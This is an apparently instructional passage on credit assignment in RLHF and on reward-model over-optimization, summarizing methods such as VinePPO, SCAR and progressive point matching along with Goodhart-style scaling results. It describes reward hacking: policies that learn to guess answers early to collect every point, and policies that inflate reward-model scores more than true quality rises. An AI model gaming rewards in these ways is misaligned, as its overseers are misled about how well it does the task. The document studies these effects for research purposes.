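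## Do scores for steps, sentences or tokens solve the problem?

Scoring the parts of a response can make learning much faster by showing which sentence or step mattered, but it solves only part of the problem because the scores can also point to the wrong one.

Scores for steps, sentences or tokens can come from a model that judges each step, from fresh rollouts that start partway through a response, from dividing the final score among the parts, from a teacher model's token probabilities, or from a comparison with a reference solution. All of these require extra computation or labels, and most can introduce errors that a single final score doesn't have.

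### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Extra rewards can change which response scores highest. In the two-token example, AB earns 10, AA earns 0, and BA and BB earn 4. If a step scorer adds 7 points for starting with B, BA and BB each total 11, so a policy that maximizes the total will choose one of them over AB.

Potential-based shaping prevents this. We choose any function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives each prefix a number, and add the change in that number to the reward at each step:

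$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Over a whole response the intermediate terms cancel, or telescope, which leaves

$$\sum_t r'_t=r(x,y)+\Phi(s_{\text{end}})-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

If the potential $\Phi$ is 0 for every finished response, all totals for a prompt shift by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same. For example, if $\Phi$ is 7 for the prefix B and 0 elsewhere, the policy gains 7 points for writing B and loses them at the end. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) credit Ng and colleagues with showing that such shaping can shorten training without changing the optimal policy.

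The benefit is smaller than it seems for policy gradients. If each token's update counts all the rewards from that token onward, the shaping terms add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$. The token's multiplier is then $r-\Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as just another baseline.

Counting only the immediate change in potential can remove more noise, but it lets errors in the potential bias the gradient, as errors in PPO's critic do at $\lambda=0$. With B's potential of 7, the policy would learn to start with B no matter what came afterward, because the update would ignore the later loss of those 7 points.

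### Judging each step

A process reward model scores each step separately. Its training labels can come from people, a language model that checks the reasoning, or rollouts that show how often a step leads to a correct answer. Cao and colleagues cite work by Lightman and colleagues (2023), in which scores based on human step labels did better than a single score for the whole solution. Human labels are expensive because someone has to read every step.

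The labels can measure whether a step is correct or whether it helps. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) argues against rewarding correctness because a logically correct step may do nothing to solve the problem. A policy could get a full score for a page of true but useless equations. A correctness score would also penalize a wrong attempt that exposes a mistake, even though such a step can be useful.

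Labels based on the chance of success avoid this problem, since they estimate the value of a prefix. But those values change with the policy, so the labels go out of date.

### Finishing the response again from the middle

We can also estimate a prefix's value without training a model to predict it. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced PPO's critic with fresh rollouts. For each prefix $s$ at the boundary between two reasoning steps, the current policy writes $K$ new completions, and the average of their rewards estimates the value:

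$$\hat V(s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is one of the new completions. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, $\hat A_t$. Training uses the new completions only to estimate values, not to update the policy directly. The resulting gradient is unbiased even with one completion per prefix.

Suppose a 1,000-token response has ten equal steps. Sampling nine completions from the start and nine from each of the nine boundaries between steps takes about 49,500 extra tokens, roughly 50 times the length of the response. That is a lot, but it is still about a millionth of the tokens needed to sample one completion for every candidate token at every position. The number is so much smaller because values are estimated only for prefixes that the policy actually reached.

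Kazemnejad and colleagues used VinePPO to train models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on math problems, with nine completions per prefix. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO needed so many fewer updates that it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and two-thirds with the large one. It also didn't need a critic, which takes up 112 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model.

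They then checked both methods' value estimates against the average result of 256 completions. Given five possible next steps, PPO's critics picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. The same critics scored well on explained variance, the usual overall measure, at 0.7 to 0.9. A critic can probably score well on that measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare two steps in the same solution.

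VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of the reference value 70% to 90% of the time, compared with at most 65% for the critic. However, if the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from nine completions can never be that close, because the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9. The high accuracy must therefore come largely from prefixes after which success or failure was nearly certain. For a prefix with a 50% chance of success, the standard error is 0.17, so a step that raises that chance by ten percentage points is hard to detect in a single rollout.

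*VinePPO*'s experiments scored responses by checking their answers. With a learned reward model, the method would have the advantage of scoring only complete responses, which the reward model learned to judge, but it would still reproduce any errors in those scores.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that feeding a prefix back into a model may not restore exactly the internal state from which the original response continued. The survey therefore recommends measuring how much repeated runs differ. Restoring the earlier state is even harder if an agent has sent an email or changed a database.

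### Dividing up the final score

SCAR leaves the policy's rollouts as they are and splits each final score among the parts of the response. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The members here are tokens, phrases or sentences. A part's credit is the average amount by which adding it raises the score, over all the orders in which one could add the parts:

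$$\mathrm{SV}_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of all $N$ parts, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for a text that keeps the parts in $S$ and replaces the others with blanks. The credits always add up to the score of the full response. SCAR can give a part negative credit, unlike the attention-based method that Cao and colleagues compare it with. In one of their movie reviews, "powerful" gets +2.2 and "moving" gets +4.0.

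An exact calculation for a response with $N$ parts needs $2^N$ scores. That is about a million for 20 sentences and $10^{301}$ for 1,000 tokens. Cao and colleagues group the parts hierarchically and use an approximation called the Owen value. The number of scores then grows only with the square of $N$.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, criticizes earlier methods for scoring partial responses, which lie outside the reward model's training data, and presents SCAR as a solution. But SCAR has a similar weakness, because a response with half its phrases blanked out is also unlike anything in that data. Cao and colleagues list among SCAR's limitations the assumption that a reward model can score such texts sensibly.

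They also prove that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true of the total reward, because SCAR doesn't change the total for any response. But PPO's update for a token counts only the rewards from that token onward. Leaving out earlier rewards is normally harmless because a later token can't affect them. Under SCAR it can, because an early token's Shapley credit depends on what comes later.

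Suppose the reward model gives 0 to any text with a blank in it. SCAR splits AB's 10 points evenly, 5 for each token. Writing B after A gains 10 points over writing another A, but the update for B uses only 5 because the other 5 went to A. If the reward model instead gave −12 to a B after a blank, B's credit would be −1 and A's would be 11. The update would push the policy away from B, even though B completes the best response. Cao and colleagues allow for keeping part of the reward at the end of the response, which would reduce this error.

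In experiments, SCAR raised the reward model's score faster than ordinary RLHF on movie reviews, summaries and dialogue. Some of the gain may not come from assigning credit accurately, because spreading the score evenly over all tokens also helped on reviews (7.73 versus 6.86) and very slightly on summaries (1.68 versus 1.60), though it hurt on dialogue.

On summaries, SCAR averaged a score of 4.35, which is 2.75 higher than ordinary RLHF. If these scores are log odds, that gap corresponds to a 94% chance that a labeler prefers the SCAR summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred it only 61.2% of the time. The summaries improved, but much less than that gap would imply, so SCAR seems to have made the policy better at getting high scores from the reward model as well as at summarizing.

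### Using the outcome to assign credit

Hindsight methods divide credit by looking back from the outcome. If an action becomes more probable once we know that the attempt succeeded, it probably contributed to the success. Bayes' rule makes this exact for an action $a$ and an outcome $z$:

$$\frac{P(a\mid s,z)}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(z\mid s,a)}{P(z\mid s)}$$

In the two-token example, the outcome "10 points" has a probability of 0.05 at the start and 0.1 after A. A doubled the chance of that outcome, so the first token's ratio is 2.

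Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate the ratio by adding the successful outcome to the prompt and using the same language model to recompute the probability of the agent's action. This needs an extra pass over the text but no new rollouts. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the method's success rate on WebShop, an online shopping test, was 73.8%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it was 91.4%, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and rose to 96.9% when the method also spread credit over neighboring steps.

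The estimate is rough because the method divides an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the same attempt, rather than by that action's probability without hindsight. Suppose the average is 0.45. A routine click with a probability of 0.9 with or without hindsight should have a ratio of 1, but gets 2. An unusual search whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.2 with hindsight should have a ratio of 10, but gets 0.44. The method can therefore give too much credit to predictable actions and too little to surprising ones that determined the outcome. Tan and colleagues limit the effect of these errors by clipping the ratio, removing negative hindsight signals from successful attempts, and keeping GRPO's ordinary advantage alongside the new one.

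### Copying a teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation gets a signal for every token from a second model, called the teacher. The policy writes a response, the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at each position, and training moves the policy's probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher's pass over the response takes about as much compute as one pass of a reward model of the same size.

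The teacher can be a stronger model, or it can be the starting policy with a reference solution in its prompt. Fu and colleagues tested the latter, called self-distillation, with the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y^{\text{ref}},y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the frozen teacher, $y^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference solution and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. In the two-token example, a teacher that has seen AB would give B a high probability after A. Even a rollout of AA would then raise the policy's probability of B, although the policy had not written it.

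This makes distillation much less dependent on lucky samples than the other methods. But the policy learns to imitate the teacher rather than maximize reward, so it also copies the teacher's mistakes. Imitating a teacher that has seen the solution is also risky because the teacher may go straight to the answer, while a policy without the solution needs to explore. Fu and colleagues warn that training with such privileged information can cause overfitting and a loss of exploration.

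### Rewarding progress toward a reference solution

Progressive point matching, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, also uses a reference solution, but only to measure progress. A language model breaks the solution into a list of reasoning points, such as intermediate results, ending with the final answer. A judge then counts how many points the policy has reached after each segment of its response. If $\phi(s)$ is that count, the reward for a segment is the increase it brings:

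$$\hat r_t=\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)$$

These rewards add up to the number of points reached by the end. That total alone would penalize a policy that missed some points because it found the answer by another route. The method therefore builds a graph of which points depend on which. It counts a point as reached once the policy has reached everything that depends on it, so a policy that reaches the final answer gets credit for every point.

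Fu and colleagues prove that the best policy is then the same as with a reward for the final answer alone, provided that some policy can reach the answer essentially every time. The condition matters because, unlike potential-based shaping, the method lets a failed attempt keep its points. Suppose a full solution earns ten points. A strategy that finds the answer half of the time and otherwise earns nothing averages 5 points, while one that always earns nine points but never finds the answer averages 9. If no better strategy exists, the method favors the one that never finds the answer.

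The case for the method rests on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the length of the average gradient estimate divided by its standard deviation. Suppose a task has $n$ subproblems, the policy solves each with probability $p$, and it earns a reward only if it solves them all. The probability of a reward is then $p^n$. The length of the average estimate is roughly proportional to $p^n$ and the standard deviation to $p^{n/2}$, so the ratio scales as $p^{n/2}$.

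For $p=0.8$, this is about 0.11 with 20 subproblems and 0.001 with 60. By the square-root rule, ignoring constant factors, raising it to 1 takes about 87 rollouts for 20 subproblems and about 650,000 for 60.

Partial credit changes how the ratio scales:

| Reward | Independent subproblems | Each subproblem depends on the one before |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for solving everything | $p^{n/2}$ | $p^{n/2}$ |
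| Share solved, applied to the whole response | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Separate reward for each turn | $n^{1/2}$ | Constant |

Going from 20 to 60 subproblems divides the ratio by 87 when there is a single reward, but only by 1.7 when the reward is the share solved. With separate rewards for independent subproblems, the ratio improves, since a longer task gives more separate rewards to learn from. For structures between the two in the table, Fu and colleagues prove that the ratio with separate rewards falls no faster than $1/\log n$, as long as large groups of subproblems don't succeed or fail together too often. Without that condition, it can fall as fast as $n^{-1/2}$.

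The theorem somewhat overstates the benefit of separate rewards, because its estimates don't subtract a baseline. When subproblems are independent, every response solves about a fraction $p$ of them, and subtracting that average would raise the value in the middle row from $n^{-1/2}$ to a constant. A baseline wouldn't help the single reward for solving everything, because that reward is nearly always 0.

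The per-turn estimate also multiplies each turn's gradient only by that turn's own reward. If later subproblems depend on earlier ones, this leaves out the main benefit of getting an early one right. The improvement over a single final reward is exponential, but part of it comes from using a simpler estimate that leaves out each turn's effect on later rewards.

### What happened in the experiments

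Fu and colleagues first tested two tasks that match the theory. In one, the policy solves a series of independent arithmetic puzzles. In the other, it applies a series of operations to a matrix, each to the result of the previous one. Separate rewards beat the other signals in both tasks. Their lead over a single final reward grew with the number of subproblems, but more slowly in the matrix task, as the theory predicts.

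They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on synthetic word problems whose solutions require 8, 16 or 24 operations. These problems have no natural turns, so they cut each response into four chunks and had a small Gemini model judge the progress. The success rates after 400 million training tokens were:

| Training signal | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
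| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Probability of the reference solution | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Self-distillation | 28.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Correctness of each chunk | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points reached, applied to the whole response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, separately for each chunk | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Separate rewards helped only on the longer problems. On the easiest problems, they did slightly worse than rewarding only the final answer, and adding correctness scores to the outcome reward cut success by more than half. That drop is good evidence that arbitrary step rewards can do harm, but not strong evidence against process reward models in general, because the judge was a small general-purpose model that saw each chunk without the text before it.

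The best result, 19.1%, also depended on two details of the method. It fell to 6.3% without an added reward for the final answer, which Fu and colleagues say helps the policy learn to format its answer and finish in time. Since they add that reward to every chunk, it may also restore some of the credit for later success that separate rewards leave out. With GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, success was 7.1%, lower than with a reward for the final answer alone.

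The hardest test used 382 math problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. Nearly every GRPO group was tied at zero, so only about 0.2% of rollouts were usable for training, compared with 95% under progressive point matching. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on responses of up to 4,096 tokens and tested it with four times that length:

| Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight |
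|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| GRPO, final answer only | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Correctness of each chunk | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Training with part of the solution in the prompt | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Points, in the reference solution's order only | 0.04% | 3.2% |
| Progressive point matching | 3.5% | 14.8% |

It is impressive that the policy learned anything here, since rewarding only the final answer taught it nothing. But 3.5% is still low, and the test seems to reuse the training problems, so the policy may partly have learned their particular solutions. The poor result for points in a fixed order suggests that the policy needs to be free to find its own way to the solution.

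On a more ordinary set of math problems, the advantage mostly disappeared. Progressive point matching solved 45.9% of held-out problems, compared with 44.1% for GRPO and 46.1% for rewarding the probability of the reference solution. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it solved 53.5%, while GRPO solved 56.0%.

With the longer response limit of 8,192 tokens, the policy also learned to game the rewards by guessing the answer early and stopping, apparently because a lucky guess earns every point at once. With the shorter limit, success was so rare that guessing earned too little reward, and the policy had to work through the intermediate points.

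This method requires a reference solution for every problem. Fu and colleagues generated theirs with Gemini models, which is easy when a stronger model can already solve the problem. Open-ended requests are harder because two excellent replies may have no points in common, so the method can't simply replace a reward model for helpfulness.

### How fine should the scores be?

There is a good case for scoring individual tokens. Someone who reads "As of my last update, Jacob Zuma" can tell from the preceding text alone that "Jacob" is the wrong word. They want the policy to be less likely to write it there. Marking the word and lowering its probability would be more direct than inferring the error from a preference between whole responses.

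Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* against making rewards as fine-grained as possible. They say that people usually judge whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, and that these are properties of sentences. A single token often means little. If the only score is a noisy one for the whole response, dividing it among hundreds of tokens can turn the reward model's quirks into strong signals about particular words.

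The two arguments are compatible because they concern different data. A person who marks a wrong name provides new information about what people want. Dividing an existing score among tokens can reveal more about how the reward model works, but it can't show which word a labeler had in mind. Token-level labels may therefore be worth collecting even if token-level credit from a response-level score is unreliable. Some preferences, such as one for clear structure, don't concern any particular token.

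Chen and colleagues' method divides the score first among sentences, then among tokens. It replaces each sentence with several variants and measures how the reward changes. A bargaining formula then sets the sentences' shares so that no important sentence gets too little. A small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within fixed limits. Each training step takes 21.2 seconds, compared with 11.7 for ordinary RLHF and 27.0 for SCAR.

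They trained Gemma-2-9B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results. The full method beat ordinary RLHF 53.0% to 36.5%, with the rest tied, and beat SCAR 48.1% to 43.1%. When judged by a separate reward model, the full method and SCAR were almost even, at 45.8% to 44.1%, and SCAR did better on a set of adversarial prompts.

The evidence that sentences are the right level is mixed. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method beat a sentence-only version by more (54.5% to 35.4%) than it beat a token-only version (48.6% to 41.6%), so the token scores seem to have contributed more to quality. With the other judge, the lead over the token-only version was larger.

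The main claim, though, is that the method makes training more stable, and the reported numbers don't establish this. Early in training, PPO's objective changed by an average of 0.0010 from one measurement to the next with the full method and 0.0113 with ordinary RLHF. The reported spreads, 0.013 and 0.034, are larger than this difference. Later in training the gap was much smaller, and ordinary RLHF had both the lowest drift from the reference policy and the lowest variation in reward scores.

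A stress test with about three times the usual learning rate is more suggestive. Rewards fell below zero and stayed there for much of training under both SCAR and the attention-based method, but remained steady under Chen and colleagues' method. This was a single illustrative run, but it fits the argument that assigning credit very finely can amplify noise, at least when updates are large.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a score among the parts of a response can't correct errors in the score. If the reward model overrates confident but false answers, a sentence-level method may accurately identify the confident sentence and reinforce it more efficiently than a single score would.

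## What happens when a policy is optimized hard against an imperfect reward model?

A policy trained against an imperfect reward model usually improves at first. If training goes on long enough, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the term alongside others for closely related problems, such as reward hacking and specification gaming. Over-optimization is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

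Responses improve less than their scores suggest, partly because choosing the highest scores also selects responses whose scores are too high by mistake. Training also moves the policy toward text outside the reward model's training data, where the reward model's mistakes can be large enough to make responses worse.

### Why the highest scores are too high

Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same spread, so the model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If we sample 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score, that score averages 3.55, but the response's true quality averages only 1.77. The other half is error, because picking the highest score favors responses that the reward model overrates.

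Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero, a response that scores $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is one half in this example. Whatever its value, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so independent noise of this kind can't explain why quality eventually falls.

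Suppose a reward model scores ordinary responses perfectly but has a blind spot for one response in 1,000. These responses are of a kind missing from its training data, such as very long and repetitive answers. Their true quality is −2, but the reward model gives each of them a 5. It still orders about 99.8% of random pairs correctly.

| Responses sampled | Noisy scores: winner's score | Noisy scores: true quality | Blind spot: winner's score | Blind spot: true quality |
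|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.74 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 4.35 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 5.00 | −2.00 |

With up to 100 samples, selecting the highest-scoring response works better with the nearly perfect reward model than with the noisy one. With 1,000 samples, the nearly perfect model does no better than random selection, and with 10,000 the selected response is almost always one of the bad ones, even though its score keeps rising as the number of samples grows.

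Reinforcement learning can reach a reward model's blind spot without drawing 10,000 samples for one prompt. Once a rollout in that blind spot gets a high score, the update makes similar rollouts more likely, and they get high scores too.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people, as the experiment on reward variance did with ArmoRM. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and checked the results with the gold model.

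The gold reward rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the optimization method. In best-of-n, the $\alpha$ term dominates early on, so the gold reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The $\beta$ term grows faster and eventually makes the gold reward fall. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the gold reward would peak at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, and return to zero at a KL divergence of 25. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning formula for the gold reward probably fails close to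 the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

For best-of-n, they calculated the KL divergence instead of measuring it. Rank all the initial policy's responses by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank $u$, while the best of $n$ draws has a rank with density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

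The distance from the initial policy is 1.4 for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, so each further increase takes many more samples.

The calculation treats ranks as continuous, which is inaccurate when the same response is sampled repeatedly. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above $10^{-12}$, the error is under 0.01 even for 60,000 samples. The formula therefore works for long answers, but it fails when only two answers are possible.

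Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. It predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion parameters, the gold reward started higher and improved less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimize sooner.

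Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget that works for one method is a poor guide to the other. The two methods looked much more alike at equal reward-model scores, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimization, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

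Like ArmoRM, the gold model may share some mistakes with the reward models it evaluates. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the gold model. If both models score confident answers too highly, for instance, the experiment would count added confidence as an improvement in quality. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the answers labelers choose and what people want.

### When the policy leaves familiar text

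Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data, such as answers much longer than any it was trained on.

More data of the same kind may not prevent over-optimization. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimization to covariate shift, a change in the inputs a model receives. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly will fit them best where it has data. Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, and the reward model can only learn a straight line. If every training response is under 300 words, the line slopes upward, and a million more short responses won't change that. A policy that learns to write 2,000 words will get very high scores. The paper concludes that RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons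 and unlimited training.

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to familiar text, but how well it protects against the reward model's errors depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model.

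Suppose, for example, that the reward model's error exceeds $t$ points with probability $1/t^2$. One response in a million is then overrated by at least 1,000 points. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Responses overrated by at least a million points raise the average even more. Writing them 0.1% of the time adds at least 1,000 points at a KL divergence of 0.02, and the other 99.9% of responses are as good as before.

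Bell-curve errors are much safer in this respect. An error of 1,000 standard deviations has a probability of roughly $e^{-500{,}000}$, so a policy would need a KL divergence of about 5,000 to raise that probability to 1%.

Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, so their warning applies mostly to future sources of reward. But quality can still fall when errors have light tails. The blind spot in the example above never adds more than 7 points, yet it ruins best-of-10,000 because all the errors are on bad responses.

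### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$.

Their theory imagines a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response has a probability $p$ of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. A policy can use the comparisons to choose among the suitable responses, but its KL divergence from a starting policy that has no information about the rewards can't exceed $K$. Its expected gain over the starting policy, $\Delta$, then satisfies

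$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof sets a separate limit for each of the two resources, and the smaller limit applies.

The limit from the KL budget comes from the cost of making good responses more common. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response is a random draw from the bell curve. Moving the whole curve up by $\Delta$ takes a KL divergence of $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so a budget of $K$ pays for a move of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Aouad and colleagues show that no other change in the probabilities can do better. For any positive number $t$, a standard inequality gives

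$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data limits the policy because $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ different responses. The policy has no information about any other response, so choosing one earns only the average reward. Even with the exact reward of every response in the comparisons, the policy could do no better than choose the best of the roughly $2pM$ that suit the prompt. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. This bound grows very slowly with $m$ because draws become much rarer with each additional standard deviation.

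Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy's gain can come within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of this upper bound when $M$ and $K$ are large. Their method compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once, then chooses the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt, within the KL budget. Random labeling errors don't change this result, because each response is in many comparisons and the errors average out.

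If data is the limiting resource, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by a factor of only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 1{,}000{,}000}{\log 1{,}000}}=\sqrt2\approx1.4$$

Using the full bound with $p=1$, the ceiling rises from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations, a factor of about 1.4. The factor is larger if few of the compared responses are relevant to a prompt. With $p=0.01$, the ceiling rises from 2.5 to 4.5 standard deviations, a factor of 1.8.

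More data also requires more optimization. With $p=1$, the KL budget at which data becomes the limit rises from 7.6 to 14.5. In best-of-n, this raises the number of samples per prompt from about 5,400 to 5.4 million.

### Testing the formula

To test the prediction about data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with a 4-billion-parameter policy and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

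They then tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every dataset size, they tried best-of-n with many values of $n$ and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also tried a reweighting method that approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in these peaks that each curve accounts for, in four of the ten settings:

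| Reward model | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten settings, the proposed curve had an $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.992. The curves for $M$ and $\sqrt M$ fit much worse, which is good evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly.

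The evidence for the square root is weaker. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ only goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root is nearly linear in $\log M$ over that range. Each curve also had a free starting point and slope, and each fit used only ten reward models. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favored the square root over plain $\log M$ for the two larger reward-model sizes, but could not distinguish between the two forms for the smallest.

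### How well do the assumptions hold?

The most important assumption is that the rewards are independent, which means that comparing two responses gives no information about a third. But a reward model is useful because it generalizes to responses that no one has compared. All the test responses in the experiment were new, so taken literally, the theorem implies that choosing among them should have gained nothing.

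Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough measure of how far preference data carries over between prompts. This makes the theory more plausible, but real reward models still aren't bound by it. A reward model that learned a general rule from a thousand comparisons, such as that correct answers beat incorrect ones, could exceed the theoretical limit from data. The limit from the KL budget is more robust because it doesn't require independence between responses, only that the starting policy rarely produces extremely high rewards.

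The reward distributions in the experiment were also not quite bell-shaped. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the tails were longer on the low-reward side. The fit was still good, so the exact shape may not matter much.

The theory also explains only why true reward would level off, not why it would fall. The reward model in the proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, and choosing responses by that score can't make them worse on average. A learned reward model's scores differ from these expected values, as they do in both examples in the first table. The noisy model's scores would match if we halved them all, while the model with the blind spot would have to give the unfamiliar responses −2.

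The gold model, which stands in for human labelers, is easier to learn from than people are. In the noisy setting, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, but the errors were random departures from one consistent set of scores. Real labelers often disagree because they have different standards, and collecting more labels doesn't remove that disagreement. The experiment also did not train a policy. Both methods chose among responses from the starting policy, whereas reinforcement learning can lead a policy to commonly produce responses that would never appear among 8,192 samples from the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

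### Over-optimization in recent training runs

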